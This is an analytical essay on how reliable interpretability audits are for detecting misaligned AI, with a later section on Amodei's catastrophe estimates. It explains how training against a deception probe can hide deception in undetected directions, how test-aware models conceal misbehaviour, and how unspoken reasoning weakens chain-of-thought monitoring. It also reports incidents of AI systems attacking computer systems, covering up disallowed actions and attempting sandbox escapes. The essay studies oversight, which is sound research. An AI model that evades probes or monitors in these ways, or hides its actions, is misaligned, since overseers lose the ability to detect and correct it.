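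Interpretability is one of four kinds of evidence that Help Net Security lists for the model's alignment, along with monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and external testing. The list does not show how much the verdict would change without interpretability. The UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design tested the model before release. The METR findings that Zvi quotes are about capability and have no bearing on whether the readings of the model's internals were right. METR thought the model was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but unlikely to be able to automate Anthropic's AI research completely.

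### Why nobody can compute the miss rate

The detection rate of an audit is the number of faults it found divided by the number that existed. For a released model, only the first number is known. Suppose auditors find eight serious faults in a model and later incidents expose two more. The detection rate is then at most 80%, and each undiscovered fault lowers it further. A lack of incidents does not show that the audit was good, because faults can stay hidden after release. The behaviour in the 2026 incidents appeared only under unusual conditions, including an open connection that was supposed to be closed, and one of the cases went unnoticed in Anthropic's records for about seven months.

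Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by making two separate catches and counting the fish that turn up in both, and the same method can give a rough estimate of how many faults an audit missed. If one audit finds a faults, another finds b, and c of them are the same, the total is roughly ab/c. With 10 faults in the first audit, 8 in the second and 4 in common, the estimate is 20, so the first audit caught about half. The calculation assumes that the two audits are independent and that every fault is equally easy to find. Two teams using the same NLA would tend to find and miss the same faults, which would make the estimate too low, and both could miss a well-hidden disposition to deceive. Outside auditors with their own tools would supply a better second count if they had similar access to the model and published everything they found.

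## What researchers conclude about reliability

Nobody can compute how many faults an audit of a real model missed, so any verdict on the reliability of interpretability is partly a judgement, and researchers disagree about it. Amodei put his strongest argument in a footnote to *The Urgency of Interpretability*, where he explains why readings of a model's internals might deserve more trust than its behaviour and sets two rules for developers who want to keep those readings trustworthy.

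### Interpretability as a held-out test

Machine-learning researchers train a model on one set of examples and test it on another, because a model can do well on its training examples just by memorising them. Amodei wrote that interpretability "should function like the test set for model alignment", with the usual methods of teaching good behaviour as the training set. Those methods mostly reward what a model writes. A model can earn the reward by behaving well or by only appearing to, and researchers can't tell which from its text. Its activations offer a separate check, provided nobody has trained them to reassure an auditor.

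Interpretability stays a separate check on a model only if developers keep it out of training. Amodei advised them to be very hesitant to train production models on interpretability readings. He also advised against using the readings too often in one production run to decide what to change, because that leaks the same information into training, though much more slowly.

Training a model to lower a probe's score can make the probe unreliable. For example, a linear probe's score for deception is w · h, where h is the activation and w is the probe's list of weights. If a developer adds this score to the quantity that training minimises, training can lower the score by making the model stop deceiving, or by making it represent deception in a direction at right angles to w, which the probe can't detect. In an activation of 10,000 numbers, 9,999 independent directions are at right angles to w,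 so the probe could find no deception in a model that is as deceptive as before.

Consulting the readings does damage through selection. Take an audit with a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%, and suppose a developer retrains a flagged model until some version passes. If the fault is stubborn, each retraining might have only a 10% chance of producing a sound model. Of the retrained versions, 90% are then faulty and a tenth of those pass, while 10% are sound and 95% of those pass. The chance that the version the developer finally accepts is faulty is

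0.09 / (0.09 + 0.095) ≈ 49%

When the same audit was used once on models of which 10% were faulty, a cleared model had a 1.2% chance of a fault. The audit is the same here, but the developer kept trying new versions until it wrongly cleared one. This example assumes that the audit's errors are independent from one version to the next. The problem gets worse if the developer also learns which changes make flags disappear. Even so, Amodei seems right to rank training on the tool's readings as the greater danger, because such training can adjust billions of weights at every step, while a pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit of information.

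Amodei's rule is in tension with his analogy of a doctor who scans, treats and scans again, since each new scan makes the test less independent. He attached the footnote to the sentence containing that analogy, so he evidently saw the problem.

The comparison with a test set is also limited because an internal reading doesn't come with a correct answer, as the examples in an ordinary test set do. Keeping a natural language autoencoder (NLA) out of training protects its signal from contamination but doesn't stop it from inventing claims. The check Amodei wanted requires a tool that is both independent of training and accurate, and his argument doesn't establish accuracy.

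Developers now check their alignment signals throughout training. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tracking flags for misaligned behaviour across reinforcement learning steps and using them to decide whether to continue or modify a run. Those flags need not come from a model's internals, but selecting runs by a signal works the same way whatever its source. At Anthropic, Lindsey wants interpretability to catch misaligned behaviour as it happens, both during training and after release. Neither approach trains the model on the readings, but both involve the repeated checks that Amodei said to limit.

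Developers have good reason to accept some leakage, because a developer who learns of a fault only at the end has more work to throw away. A developer could use one tool during training and hold back another until the final audit. That would help to the extent that the two tools miss different faults.

### Nanda's case against high reliability

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, responded to Amodei's essay in a personal capacity in May 2025. He first read Amodei as claiming that interpretability was the only reliable way to detect deception in advanced AI, but he withdrew this and apologised after reading the essay more closely. Amodei had added in a footnote that he did not mean to present interpretability as the only tool for reducing risk. Nanda still disputed the weaker claim that interpretability offers a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards,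 though he had once believed both claims.

He accepts that a deceptive model could say whatever its testers want to hear, and that faking its internal processing seems harder. But he objects that people hold behavioural tests to a strict standard and do not apply it to interpretability. He uses "high reliability" to mean something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophic outcome, though he is not attached to the number and is talking mainly about superintelligent systems. That standard is far higher than the "most" in Anthropic's 2027 goal, so Anthropic could meet its goal even if he is right about everything.

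Some of his reasons concern the quality of the readings. Superposition can spread a concept across many neurons, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) make errors and leave things out. According to Astral Codex Ten, by 2024 and 2025 teams that mapped the same model were getting different results, and a feature labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text, or to text with no visible connection to religion. Researchers also have no record of a model's actual computations to check their maps against, so they use substitutes of varying quality and cannot easily tell whether they are making progress.

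Nanda's next reason is that models seem to contain some clean structure along with a long tail of odd heuristics, special cases and half-learned habits. He guesses that important capabilities such as deception belong to the clean part, but he can't be sure. If they don't, an auditor could understand the clean part without understanding those capabilities.

The hardest problem is showing that a model has no mechanism for deception. Nanda asks whether an auditor would need to understand 90% of the model to do this, or 99%, or 99.99%. If a small model has a billion concepts, as Amodei guesses, understanding 99.99% of them would leave 100,000 unexamined. The two men hold similar views on finding evidence of danger. Amodei called interpretability the most likely source of "smoking gun" evidence that AI is dangerous, and Nanda is also more optimistic about using it to demonstrate misalignment than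 to rule it out. The planted-fault experiments fit this pattern, since the audits miss most of the time but are still worth taking seriously when they find something.

Nanda also worried that the field's best results came from toy models or old ones, and that interpreting larger models would take a great deal of AI labour, which introduces its own errors. This objection has weakened more than his others because Anthropic has since used NLAs and the Jacobian lens on its leading models, but the worry about AI labour still applies to an NLA, which is itself a language model. Finally, he worried that a capable model might learn to arrange its computation so that the specific tools auditors use cannot read it. Training on those tools' readings would encourage a model to do this, so his concern is a reason to keep Amodei's rule.

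Nanda is not very confident in these views. He calls forecasting research highly questionable and says he cannot reason well about what thousands of AI systems working on interpretability might discover. He thinks such systems could be the best hope for high reliability, provided they are aligned or controlled well enough to use. The powerful AI that Amodei calls a "country of geniuses" might therefore have to build the interpretability tools he compares to an MRI.

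### Several imperfect safeguards

Nanda proposes instead to combine defences that fail in different ways. The black-box methods include having a second model read the chain of thought, editing that reasoning so that the model believes it has ruled out a test, questioning many copies that cannot coordinate, and setting traps. Interpretability adds probes that take little compute, helps convince a model that it is not being tested, and provides explanations of strange behaviour that researchers can check by other means. He would keep an internal method that is no more accurate than the behavioural ones, as long as it tends to catch different cases.

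A rough calculation shows how much that last condition matters. Suppose each safeguard catches 60% of dangerous models. If their failures are independent, eight safeguards together miss 0.4⁸, or about 0.07%, of dangerous models, so they catch more than Nanda's 99.9%. If they all fail on the same models, eight catch only 60%, the same as one. Adding safeguards also increases false alarms. If each wrongly flags 5% of sound models, again independently, the eight together would flag about 34% of them.

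For monitoring a model in use, Nanda suggests running a probe on everything and a more resource-intensive check only on what the probe flags. If the probe catches 95% of bad actions and wrongly flags 10% of good ones, and the second check confirms 80% of the bad actions and 5% of the good ones it is run on, together they catch 76% of bad actions and wrongly flag 0.5% of good ones. This gives a much lower false alarm rate but misses some bad actions, and the second check has to run on only about a tenth of ordinary traffic. These rates are invented, but the trade-off is general.

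In 2025 Nanda thought that reading a model's chain of thought was an easier gain than interpretability. He argued that a model working at the limit of its ability probably has to write down its intermediate steps, where they can be read. Later evidence partly contradicts this. Besides Mythos 5.2's unspoken reasoning, Lindsey cites OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less monitorable than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Weaker black-box monitoring makes white-box tools more valuable, even if those tools have not improved.

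Behavioural tests are still useful, though. OpenAI studied models that often reason about what they are expected to do in a test, and found that they respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. People had expected models to behave best when they knew someone was watching. Models that scored better on the test also tended to do better in production, so the test was a fair guide to which model would misbehave less, even though it was a poor guide to how often a model would misbehave. This is roughly what one would expect from an imperfect method in Nanda's portfolio.

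### The dispute over full reverse engineering

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott are more sceptical in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They regard a neural network as a complex system, like the weather or a brain, whose behaviour does not reduce to parts that a person could follow. They argue that an explanation short enough to understand would leave out most of what the model does. They would rather start with patterns across the whole network and focus less on individual neurons and circuits. Hendrycks had already left interpretability out of his 2021 list of unsolved problems in machine-learning safety, and when Google DeepMind later changed course, he called the outcome entirely foreseeable.

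Nanda now partly agrees with them. After interviewing him for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Robert Wiblin reported that Nanda thought the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead" and saw no way to understand deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument is a stronger objection to the method Amodei was excited about in 2025 than to the goal he set. A detector that measures a pattern spread over a whole layer is still interpretability by his definition, and it might catch a deceptive model without anyone tracing a circuit.

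Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, the essay behind the October 2026 argument over superposition, gives the best answer from those who still want to understand whole models. He returns to InceptionV1, an image model in which interpretability researchers first ran into trouble. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and researchers could make sense of almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata blames flaws in the architecture, which made the later layers overflow, and weak tools, which made the result look worse than it was. He reports that ordinary architectural improvements, with no change in the model's size or training data, made 99 to 100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret.

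If this is right, the muddle was a design fault that engineers have since largely fixed by accident, and Hendrycks and Hiscott were wrong to treat it as the natural condition of a complex system. Cammarata also responds to the point about human understanding. He wants researchers to run experiments on networks "at agentic scale", where AI agents could study millions of neurons that no person would have time to read about. People would then have to trust the agents' account, which raises one of Nanda's worries again.

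Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis. Zvi warns against reading it as a jump from 1.7% of a language model's neurons being interpretable to 90%, because the two figures measure different things. Dean Ball of OpenAI was delighted by the essay, but he acknowledges in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* that Cammarata might be right about the finding and wrong about what it means. Ball also recalls a remark by Chris Olah, the Anthropic co-founder who started much of this research, that a large part of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

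Even with a complete list of a model's named parts, researchers would still have to explain the connections between them. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) describe the hope of reading a network the way a programmer reads a program, and how superposition makes this difficult. Superposition makes the directions of unrelated features overlap, so the calculated connection between two features can be strong even if they never occur together. A wiring diagram would then show a connection that the model never uses. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many calculated connections went unused across millions of tokens.

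Turner and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, want to find and delete these false connections, leaving a sparser network that shows the circuits the model really learned. They score each connection by how much it changes the output and whether the change helps. Their model has a single layer. They also assume superposition, which Cammarata disputes, so the two most hopeful lines of work are based on different views of the problem. Ambitious interpretability looks more promising than it did to its critics in 2025, but neither paper tests whether an auditor could use its method to find a planted fault.

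### Google DeepMind's change of strategy

On 1 December 2025, Nanda and seven colleagues announced in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had stopped trying to completely reverse-engineer neural networks. They would instead work on problems that must be solved for artificial general intelligence (AGI) to go well, and judge their progress by results on concrete tasks.

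The team was disappointed with what ambitious interpretability work had achieved, including its own. SAEs still reconstructed activations with significant error, which showed no sign of going away. Experiments that switched off part of a model gave results that were hard to interpret because other parts compensated. Most existing techniques struggled with the behaviour that now mattered, that of large models using tools and reasoning at length. Models had also become better subjects for research. Unlike earlier models, they showed hints of scheming and of recognising tests, so researchers could study these behaviours directly. The team thought AGI was likely enough to arrive in two to five years that it preferred work that would be useful by then.

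They recommend starting with a distant aim, such as stopping models from behaving differently when tested, and a "proxy task", an experiment on a present-day model whose result would show progress towards that aim. They advise trying the simplest tools first and building something new only when those fail. The DeepMind team regretted having judged SAEs for so long by reconstruction scores, which rose without showing what SAEs were useful for. The team changed its mind only after testing SAEs on tasks such as detecting harmful prompts.

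Their model case came from Anthropic. Before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had dropped to zero, because the model had become much better at noticing tests. Lindsey's team subtracted a direction for test awareness from the model's activations, and misbehaviour reappeared at a rate of roughly 8%. They had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. This is one of the few cases in which interpretability corrected an audit while the answer could still matter. Google DeepMind cautions that it is hard to verify that such a change reveals how the model would behave outside a test and is not a side effect of the intervention.

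The researchers see a danger in their own approach too. A lie detector that responds only to an explicit thought such as "I should lie now" would score very well on a benchmark of explicit liars but miss a strategic liar. A proxy task therefore has the same weakness as a planted fault, and the researchers advise others to keep asking how the proxy could differ from what they care about.

Others objected to the whole approach. *the pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that measuring interpretability against black-box methods rewards whatever beats the baseline, even if nobody understands the model better. Its example is the NLA, which on this view fails by both standards, since nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a description and the description may be invented. In the discussion that followed DeepMind's announcement, one safety researcher argued that planning backwards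 from impact discourages the curiosity behind great discoveries. Newton and Darwin could hardly have said in advance what their theories would be for. The DeepMind authors had granted part of this. They call reverse engineering one bet among several, do not ask anyone to stop pursuing it, and allow short periods of curiosity-driven work, usually about two weeks.

Most of the field had not followed them at that point. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that pragmatic interpretability has 30 to 60 full-time staff, while the site's page on *Reverse engineering* estimates 100 to 200 for that approach. The categories overlap, since Lee Sharkey is listed under both. Olah is listed under reverse engineering and Amodei, perhaps surprisingly, under the pragmatic approach.

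### Anthropic's new priorities

Just over a year after DeepMind's announcement, Lindsey published an update on a similar change at Anthropic. His team had moved from seeking full mechanistic understanding to work that should help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team is monitoring for unspoken misalignment, tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour, and studying the basic science of how models think and generalise. It studies that basic science at more than one level of abstraction, so it is no longer looking only for a complete list of small components.

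DeepMind stressed its disappointment with the old programme, but Lindsey begins with why developers need new interpretability work. They need it to understand misaligned behaviour, catch it as it occurs, and anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment. He also thinks his concern about written reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy white-box monitors.

His other main reason is the series of incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up disallowed actions. Anthropic has to find out why they happened and explain this clearly to the public. The answers often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or which details of its situation drove the decision, and these are natural questions for people who study its internals. The team has put considerable effort into Anthropic's investigations of its cybersecurity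 incidents and of the case at the UK AI Security Institute. He does not cite the 2027 goal in any of this reasoning.

The case for calling the change a retreat starts from Amodei's essay, where he wrote that results on circuits and the first auditing experiments had made him feel the field was on the verge of cracking interpretability. Twenty months later, and six weeks after Anthropic dropped its only public target for interpretability, the team that produced those results has moved much of its effort elsewhere.

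Building a monitor for unspoken misalignment is a more direct way to try to detect it than mapping every circuit. The test-awareness experiment on Sonnet 4.5 worked even though the researchers understood the model very incompletely. DeepMind's experience with SAEs suggests that a team can spend a year improving its maps and learn little about whether they would detect problems. Anthropic has not given up on mechanisms, however, since Turner and colleagues published their work on reading networks like programs as recently as August 2026.

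The second reading fits the direction of the work better, while the first fits its timing. Research that produces useful results 6 to 18 months after December 2026 will do so between June 2027 and June 2028. That is too late if "by 2027" means before the year begins, but may be in time if it means by the end of the year. Anthropic could reach the goal sooner with the tools it already has, but its investigators found the white-box evidence on Mythos 5 inconclusive even when they knew exactly where to look. Lindsey still lists evaluating the monitors as urgent work, and until someone does it, Anthropic cannot know their detection rate or false-alarm rate.

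## Amodei's stated probabilities of catastrophe

Amodei wants interpretability to mature quickly because he thinks AI could go disastrously wrong, and since 2023 he has given estimates of how likely that is. People in the field call such an estimate a p(doom), short for "probability of doom". Journalists usually quote his 2025 figure of one in four. On three other documented occasions, he gave a different figure or did not dispute one given by an interviewer.

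| Date and setting | Figure | Question | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023, Fortune Brainstorm Tech conference | "maybe 10% or 20%" | Is he an optimist or a pessimist about AI? | AI "will go wrong" |
| Probably late 2023, *The Logan Bartlett Show* | 10–25% | How likely is an AI catastrophe? | A catastrophe for human civilisation |
| September 2025, Axios AI+ DC Summit | 25% | What is his p(doom)? | Things go "really, really badly" |
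| June 2026, Bloomberg's *The Circuit* | 10–25%, quoted by the interviewer | Could something Anthropic built be the cause? | Civilisational collapse |

### What he said each time

Oreskovic (2023), in *A.I. could become too independent for us to control*, reports the first answer, which Amodei gave when Jeremy Kahn of Fortune asked whether he was an optimist or a pessimist. Amodei guessed that things would go really well, but with a 10% or 20% risk that "this" would go wrong. He had just sorted the risks into three groups: short-term problems such as bias and misinformation; medium-term risks that people might misuse models that had become good at science, engineering and biology; and long-term risks that systems might become too autonomous to stop and, at the extreme, might threaten human existence. He can hardly have meant bias and misinformation, which had already arrived, but he could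 have meant serious misuse as well as loss of control.

The range of 10–25% is harder to trace. It probably comes from a podcast by Logan Bartlett, a software investor. The episode's chapter list in AIPressRoom's *Anthropic CEO on Leaving OpenAI and Predictions for Future of AI* includes "Probability of AI Catastrophe" but no figure. Cryptorank's *AI CEO Warns of a 25% Chance of Catastrophe* gives the range and describes the event as a catastrophe with far-reaching consequences for human civilisation, but doesn't name the interview.

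By 2025 the same range was being reported as the chance of human extinction. An Axios column defined p(doom) as the probability that superintelligent AI destroys humanity, gave Amodei's as 10–25%, and described this as the chance that AI "wipes away our species". That is a more drastic outcome than a catastrophe or even the collapse of civilisation, either of which humanity could survive.

At the Axios summit on 17 September 2025, Axios chief executive Jim VandeHei asked Amodei for his p(doom). According to Axios' *Amodei on AI*, he replied "I really hate that term", then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". Axios again explained the term as the probability that AI destroys humanity, so the extinction reading came from the question rather than Amodei's answer. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go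 really, really badly'* reworded the bad outcome as a "society-ending disaster". The headline of Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO warns of a 25% chance* linked the 25% to job losses and security risks, although the line below listed those separately from that figure.

Amodei did not define his answer, but it seems to cover a mixture of autonomous AI, threats to national security and economic upheaval. The same interview included his prediction of a white-collar "bloodbath", as Axios' *Washington's next big debate* (2025) describes, and Windows Central reports that it also dealt with interpretability and models that cheat on their tests.

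His answer also suggests that he was speaking loosely, because his two outcomes add up to 100%. That leaves no room for a merely disappointing future, or one in which AI cures diseases and also puts millions out of work. Ordinary job losses also cannot be enough to count as "really, really badly", because he expects them. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, as quoted by Axios, he wrote that he thinks AI "will disrupt 50% of entry-level white-collar jobs" within one to five years. If such losses counted, his 25% would have to be much higher.

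The 2026 restatement is weaker than its published summary suggests. According to the summary, which accompanies *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), a transcript of the extended Bloomberg interview, he reaffirmed a 10–25% chance of civilisational collapse. In the broadcast version, *Inside Anthropic*, the interviewer, Emily Chang, supplied both the range and the word "collapse", and Amodei accepted her premise without offering a new estimate. She asked whether something Anthropic built might cause a collapse. Amodei said he hoped not and compared his company to an airline that is ten times safer than its rivals but cannot guarantee that its planes will never crash. Chang answered that nobody would board a plane with a 25% chance of crashing. "That's right. 25% is too high," he said, adding that Anthropic was trying to make the probability much lower.

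### Why the figures do not show a trend

The rise in Amodei's stated probabilities between 2023 and 2025, and their fall by 2026, do not show that his level of worry changed, because the outcomes were worded differently. A broader event is at least as probable as a narrower one that it contains, so a person's answer can rise when the question changes even if their beliefs do not.

Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to losing control of AI, 8% to a war, dictatorship or mass-casualty attack that AI makes possible, and 7% to economic breakdown, and that only one of these can happen. This person would answer 10% if asked about loss of control, 18% if asked about violent catastrophes of any kind, and 25% if asked whether things will go really badly. The numbers are invented, but the answers cover Amodei's whole published range even though the person's views stay the same. A real change in his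 views could also go unnoticed, for example if he came to fear extinction less and economic breakdown more.

None of the four figures has a time limit, which makes them even harder to compare. A 25% chance of disaster by 2030 is far more alarming than a 25% chance by 2100. The width of the range also doesn't show that Amodei changed his view, since its upper end was already 25% in 2023.

His other remarks are better evidence of how his views have changed, but they are mixed. In the June 2026 interview he said he was "increasingly optimistic" that humanity would get through the transition. Three months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer and that developers must slow down. He evidently thought the situation had become more urgent, but he does not seem to have published a new probability of catastrophe.

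### What the numbers rest on

Amodei appears never to have published a model behind his figures, a breakdown by type of disaster, or an account of how any result from Anthropic's research raised or lowered them. The closest he has come to a derivation is his answer to Chang, in which he said the probability came from a "very straightforward recipe" consisting of the technology, the existence of many countries and many companies, and the new companies that would appear if existing ones left a gap. These factors explain why he thinks one careful developer cannot remove the risk, but they don't explain his figure of 25%, since someone else might get 5% or 60% from them.

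*The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei's longest treatment of the dangers, gives neither an overall probability of catastrophe nor a breakdown by type of danger. In a passage quoted in Zvi's *On The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that nothing in the essay "is intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood". He asks readers to imagine his "country of geniuses", with a population of 50 million, appearing in about 2027, and sorts the dangers into five kinds: the AI's own hostile aims, its use by terrorists and others bent on destruction, its use to seize power, economic disruption, and the indirect effects of very rapid change.

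This is a sensible way to discuss dangers that nobody can quantify, but it is hard to reconcile with the percentage he gave on a conference stage four months earlier. Hindustan Times' *Dario Amodei doubles down on AI risks, and calls out the industry* quotes him as optimistic that alignment training, mechanistic interpretability, safeguards and rules for society can together deal with the first kind of danger. If so, progress on the 2027 goal should lower his probability, but he has never said by how much.

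Anthropic's formal risk assessments rate the catastrophic misalignment risk from Mythos 5.1 as "low", but that rating covers one existing model, while Amodei's 25% concerns everything the industry might build. The 25% also cannot be used as the share of faulty models when calculating what an audit's result means, because the world could go badly through misuse of a model that has no fault.

Amodei's fullest account of how to think about the risk is in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026), an essay that mainly outlines legislation. He argues that the risks depend on choices and that "with the right choices, we can make them very small". He rejects the idea that building AI is "like rolling a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on how well they can look inside it.

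This does not contradict the 25%, but it does change what the 25% has to mean. An overall probability of disaster averages over good and bad choices. If g is the chance that people choose well, the overall risk is

g × (risk after good choices) + (1 − g) × (risk after bad choices)

If the "very small" risk when people choose well is 2%, and bad choices lead to disaster half the time, an overall risk of 25% implies only about a 52% chance that people will choose well. Even if bad choices always led to disaster, Amodei would have to expect them about 23% of the time. On this reading, his 25% is largely a forecast of how companies and governments will behave, and interpretability research can inform only part of it.

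Zvi objects that Amodei asserts the hopeful half of this view without arguing for it. He grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but finds no explanation of why Amodei believes much more powerful AI can be built safely, or why Anthropic would notice if it couldn't be. The objection seems right. The drop in sandbox-escape attempts from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 somewhat supports the claim that developers' choices matter, but it is weak evidence that the right choices would make the risk from a "country of geniuses" very small.

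### Other people's estimates

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10–20%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. The range is similar to Amodei's, but it is for a much narrower event. But Hinton also told CNN that "anybody who estimates probabilities like that is really just making a wild guess," as quoted in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*.

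Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks and the founder of AMI Labs, agrees that any figure is a wild guess, but he thinks doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". According to a Fortune headline of 1 October 2026, he says he has "zero concerns" about extinction and calls Amodei "deluded". At the other extreme, the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has put the probability at 99.99%. When informed people disagree this widely, the public can learn little from an individual figure beyond whether the person who gave it considers the danger negligible, serious or nearly certain.

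Seeing how AI turns out would also do little to show which estimate was better. A good outcome would be only 1.2 times as likely under a 10% estimate of disaster as under a 25% one (90% divided by 75%).

In September 2026, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, publicly agreed. He put the probability above 10% within the next decade, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

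Hubinger's estimate is for the death of all humans within ten years, while Amodei has specified neither an outcome nor a period. A person could accept both estimates by assigning more than 10 percentage points to extinction by 2036 and the rest of Amodei's 25 to lesser or later disasters. Hubinger's lower number therefore does not mean he is more hopeful. But Hubinger's remark about the missing plan is hard to reconcile with Amodei's confidence in Part 2, unless the "right choices" include waiting until somebody has a plan.

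### Are the numbers marketing?

Critics have long accused Amodei of frightening people for profit. They argue that a product that might end civilisation sounds powerful, which could attract investors, and that frightened legislators might pass rules only large companies can afford to follow. Nvidia, which sells the chips that most AI companies use, made the accusation about regulation in 2025. According to Fortune (2025), it described his position as "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source" and added that this was no race to the top. Anthropic replied that he had never claimed only Anthropic could build safe AI, and that the national transparency standard he wanted would apply to Anthropic too.

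In June 2026, Chang raised with Amodei the charge that his predictions of job losses were marketing. She said that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, thinks such talk scares people, and that others call it "doom marketing". Amodei answered that he always discusses remedies too, that social media reduces his arguments to three-second clips, and that "the idea that this is cheap marketing is itself cheap marketing". When she raised a similar suspicion about Mythos Preview, he said that holding it back had hurt the company enormously.

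Critics repeated the charge after Hubinger's post, which appeared weeks before Anthropic's stock market flotation. Some people thought the post was a calculated attempt to stir up fear, while others saw a public relations disaster. Axios replied to the sceptics that dozens of AI company employees it had spoken to, who see models before the public does, had sounded increasingly frightened for months. Coxon had anticipated the accusation and wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt".

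The timing of Amodei's figures counts somewhat against the charge. He gave his first estimate in 2023, when Anthropic was a small company, and the number did not rise as the flotation approached. Hinton left Google in 2023 and has no such company to promote, yet he gives a similar figure for a worse event. But a sincere warning can still be good for business, and Amodei's critics have interests of their own. Nvidia opposes the export controls he supports, and LeCun's company is pursuing a different approach to AI. None of this makes the 25% more or less accurate, because it is a guess even if Amodei is sincere.

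Some critics accuse Amodei of understating the danger. Zvi complains that he writes of "autonomy risks" in the January essay instead of saying that everyone might die, and that he dismisses people more worried than himself as quasi-religious. Coxon writes that many executives across the industry choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express more fear in private conversations. If that is true of Amodei, his public estimate is lower than his real one, but nobody outside those conversations can check.

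## The argument for a safety-focused company at the frontier

Anyone who puts the chance of AI going very badly at one in four needs a reason to build it. Amodei's reason is the effect a careful company has on the rest of the industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei explains that he helped found Anthropic because he thought the world would face less danger from AI with such a company than without one. His essays and interviews supply four premises for that conclusion:

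1. Others will build powerful AI whether or not Anthropic does.
2. A company can build AI responsibly and still compete.
3. Its example pulls rivals towards better practices, through recruits, customers, the media and regulators.
4. The pull is stronger from the frontier.

### The premises in Amodei's words

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the formula for powerful AI is very simple and the rewards are enormous, so "if one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast". He added that authoritarian countries would keep going even if every company in the democracies stopped. The race to the top depends mainly on the claim about a single company, because Anthropic's founders were deciding only whether to take part themselves.

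In September 2026, Amodei described Anthropic's aim as showing that "it's possible to build carefully and succeed commercially". According to the January essay, Anthropic's valuation had risen more than sixfold during a year in which it publicly backed AI regulation and export controls, sometimes against government policy. Speaking out did not ruin the company, which is some evidence that a responsible company can compete, but it doesn't show much about what happens when being careful means delaying a product.

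Amodei's main evidence that rivals follow Anthropic's lead comes from hiring. He writes in Part 2 that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of "some responsible or positive practice X". When one accepts an offer, he asks, "please tell the companies you turned down that you chose Anthropic because of X". He reports that after a few candidates do this, the other companies nearly always start to take X more seriously. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand and thinks people underestimate it because it is decentralised and often implicit.

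This is first-hand testimony, and the mechanism is plausible because AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers. But while Amodei knows what he asked recruits to say, he didn't witness a rival's decision to change its practices, and the passage doesn't name a practice or a company. Zvi likes the method but worries that it could mislead rivals. A candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic may praise X to get the job, and a rival then hears that X matters more to recruits than it does.

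The essay also describes two ways to influence the industry that don't depend on embarrassing anyone. Rivals can adopt safety methods that Anthropic publishes, and detailed public analyses of risk can help governments and citizens oversee all the companies.

Amodei qualifies the last premise. He says a leading company can pull others up "with more force", but "being ahead also accelerates the field". In a footnote, he adds that the race to the top still works when the company is behind, though less powerfully. He wants everyone's practices to improve, whoever is ahead, and rejects the common reading of the phrase, that Anthropic is rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

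### Where interpretability comes in

In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei* (2024), Amodei gave interpretability as an example of the race to the top. He said that this research often drew recruits to Anthropic, and that other companies started interpretability teams after the recruits told them why they had chosen Anthropic. He thought that some rivals were inspired by the work and others didn't want to look irresponsible. Each time rivals adopted one of its practices, Anthropic lost a competitive advantage and had to "invent some new thing", which Amodei welcomed because it would "bid up the importance of doing the right thing".

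Two of Anthropic's main rivals did some interpretability research before Anthropic existed, which complicates the example. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei recalls that Chris Olah worked on mechanistic interpretability at Google and then at OpenAI before he helped found Anthropic. Anthropic may well have persuaded both companies to do more of this research, but it did not introduce them to the idea.

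In the 2025 essay, Amodei also made a commercial threat, announcing that Anthropic would try to use interpretability to gain a "unique advantage", especially in industries where customers will pay for an explanation of a decision. Mortgage lending is an obvious candidate because the law can require lenders to explain their decisions. Amodei wrote that competitors who disliked this prospect "should invest more in interpretability". The threat fits awkwardly with his view, reported by Fortune, that Anthropic's safety research is a public good to share openly. Rivals that can read Anthropic's methods for free have less reason to pay for their own, so the threat weakens as Anthropic publishes more. Anthropic could still profit by being first to turn published methods into products.

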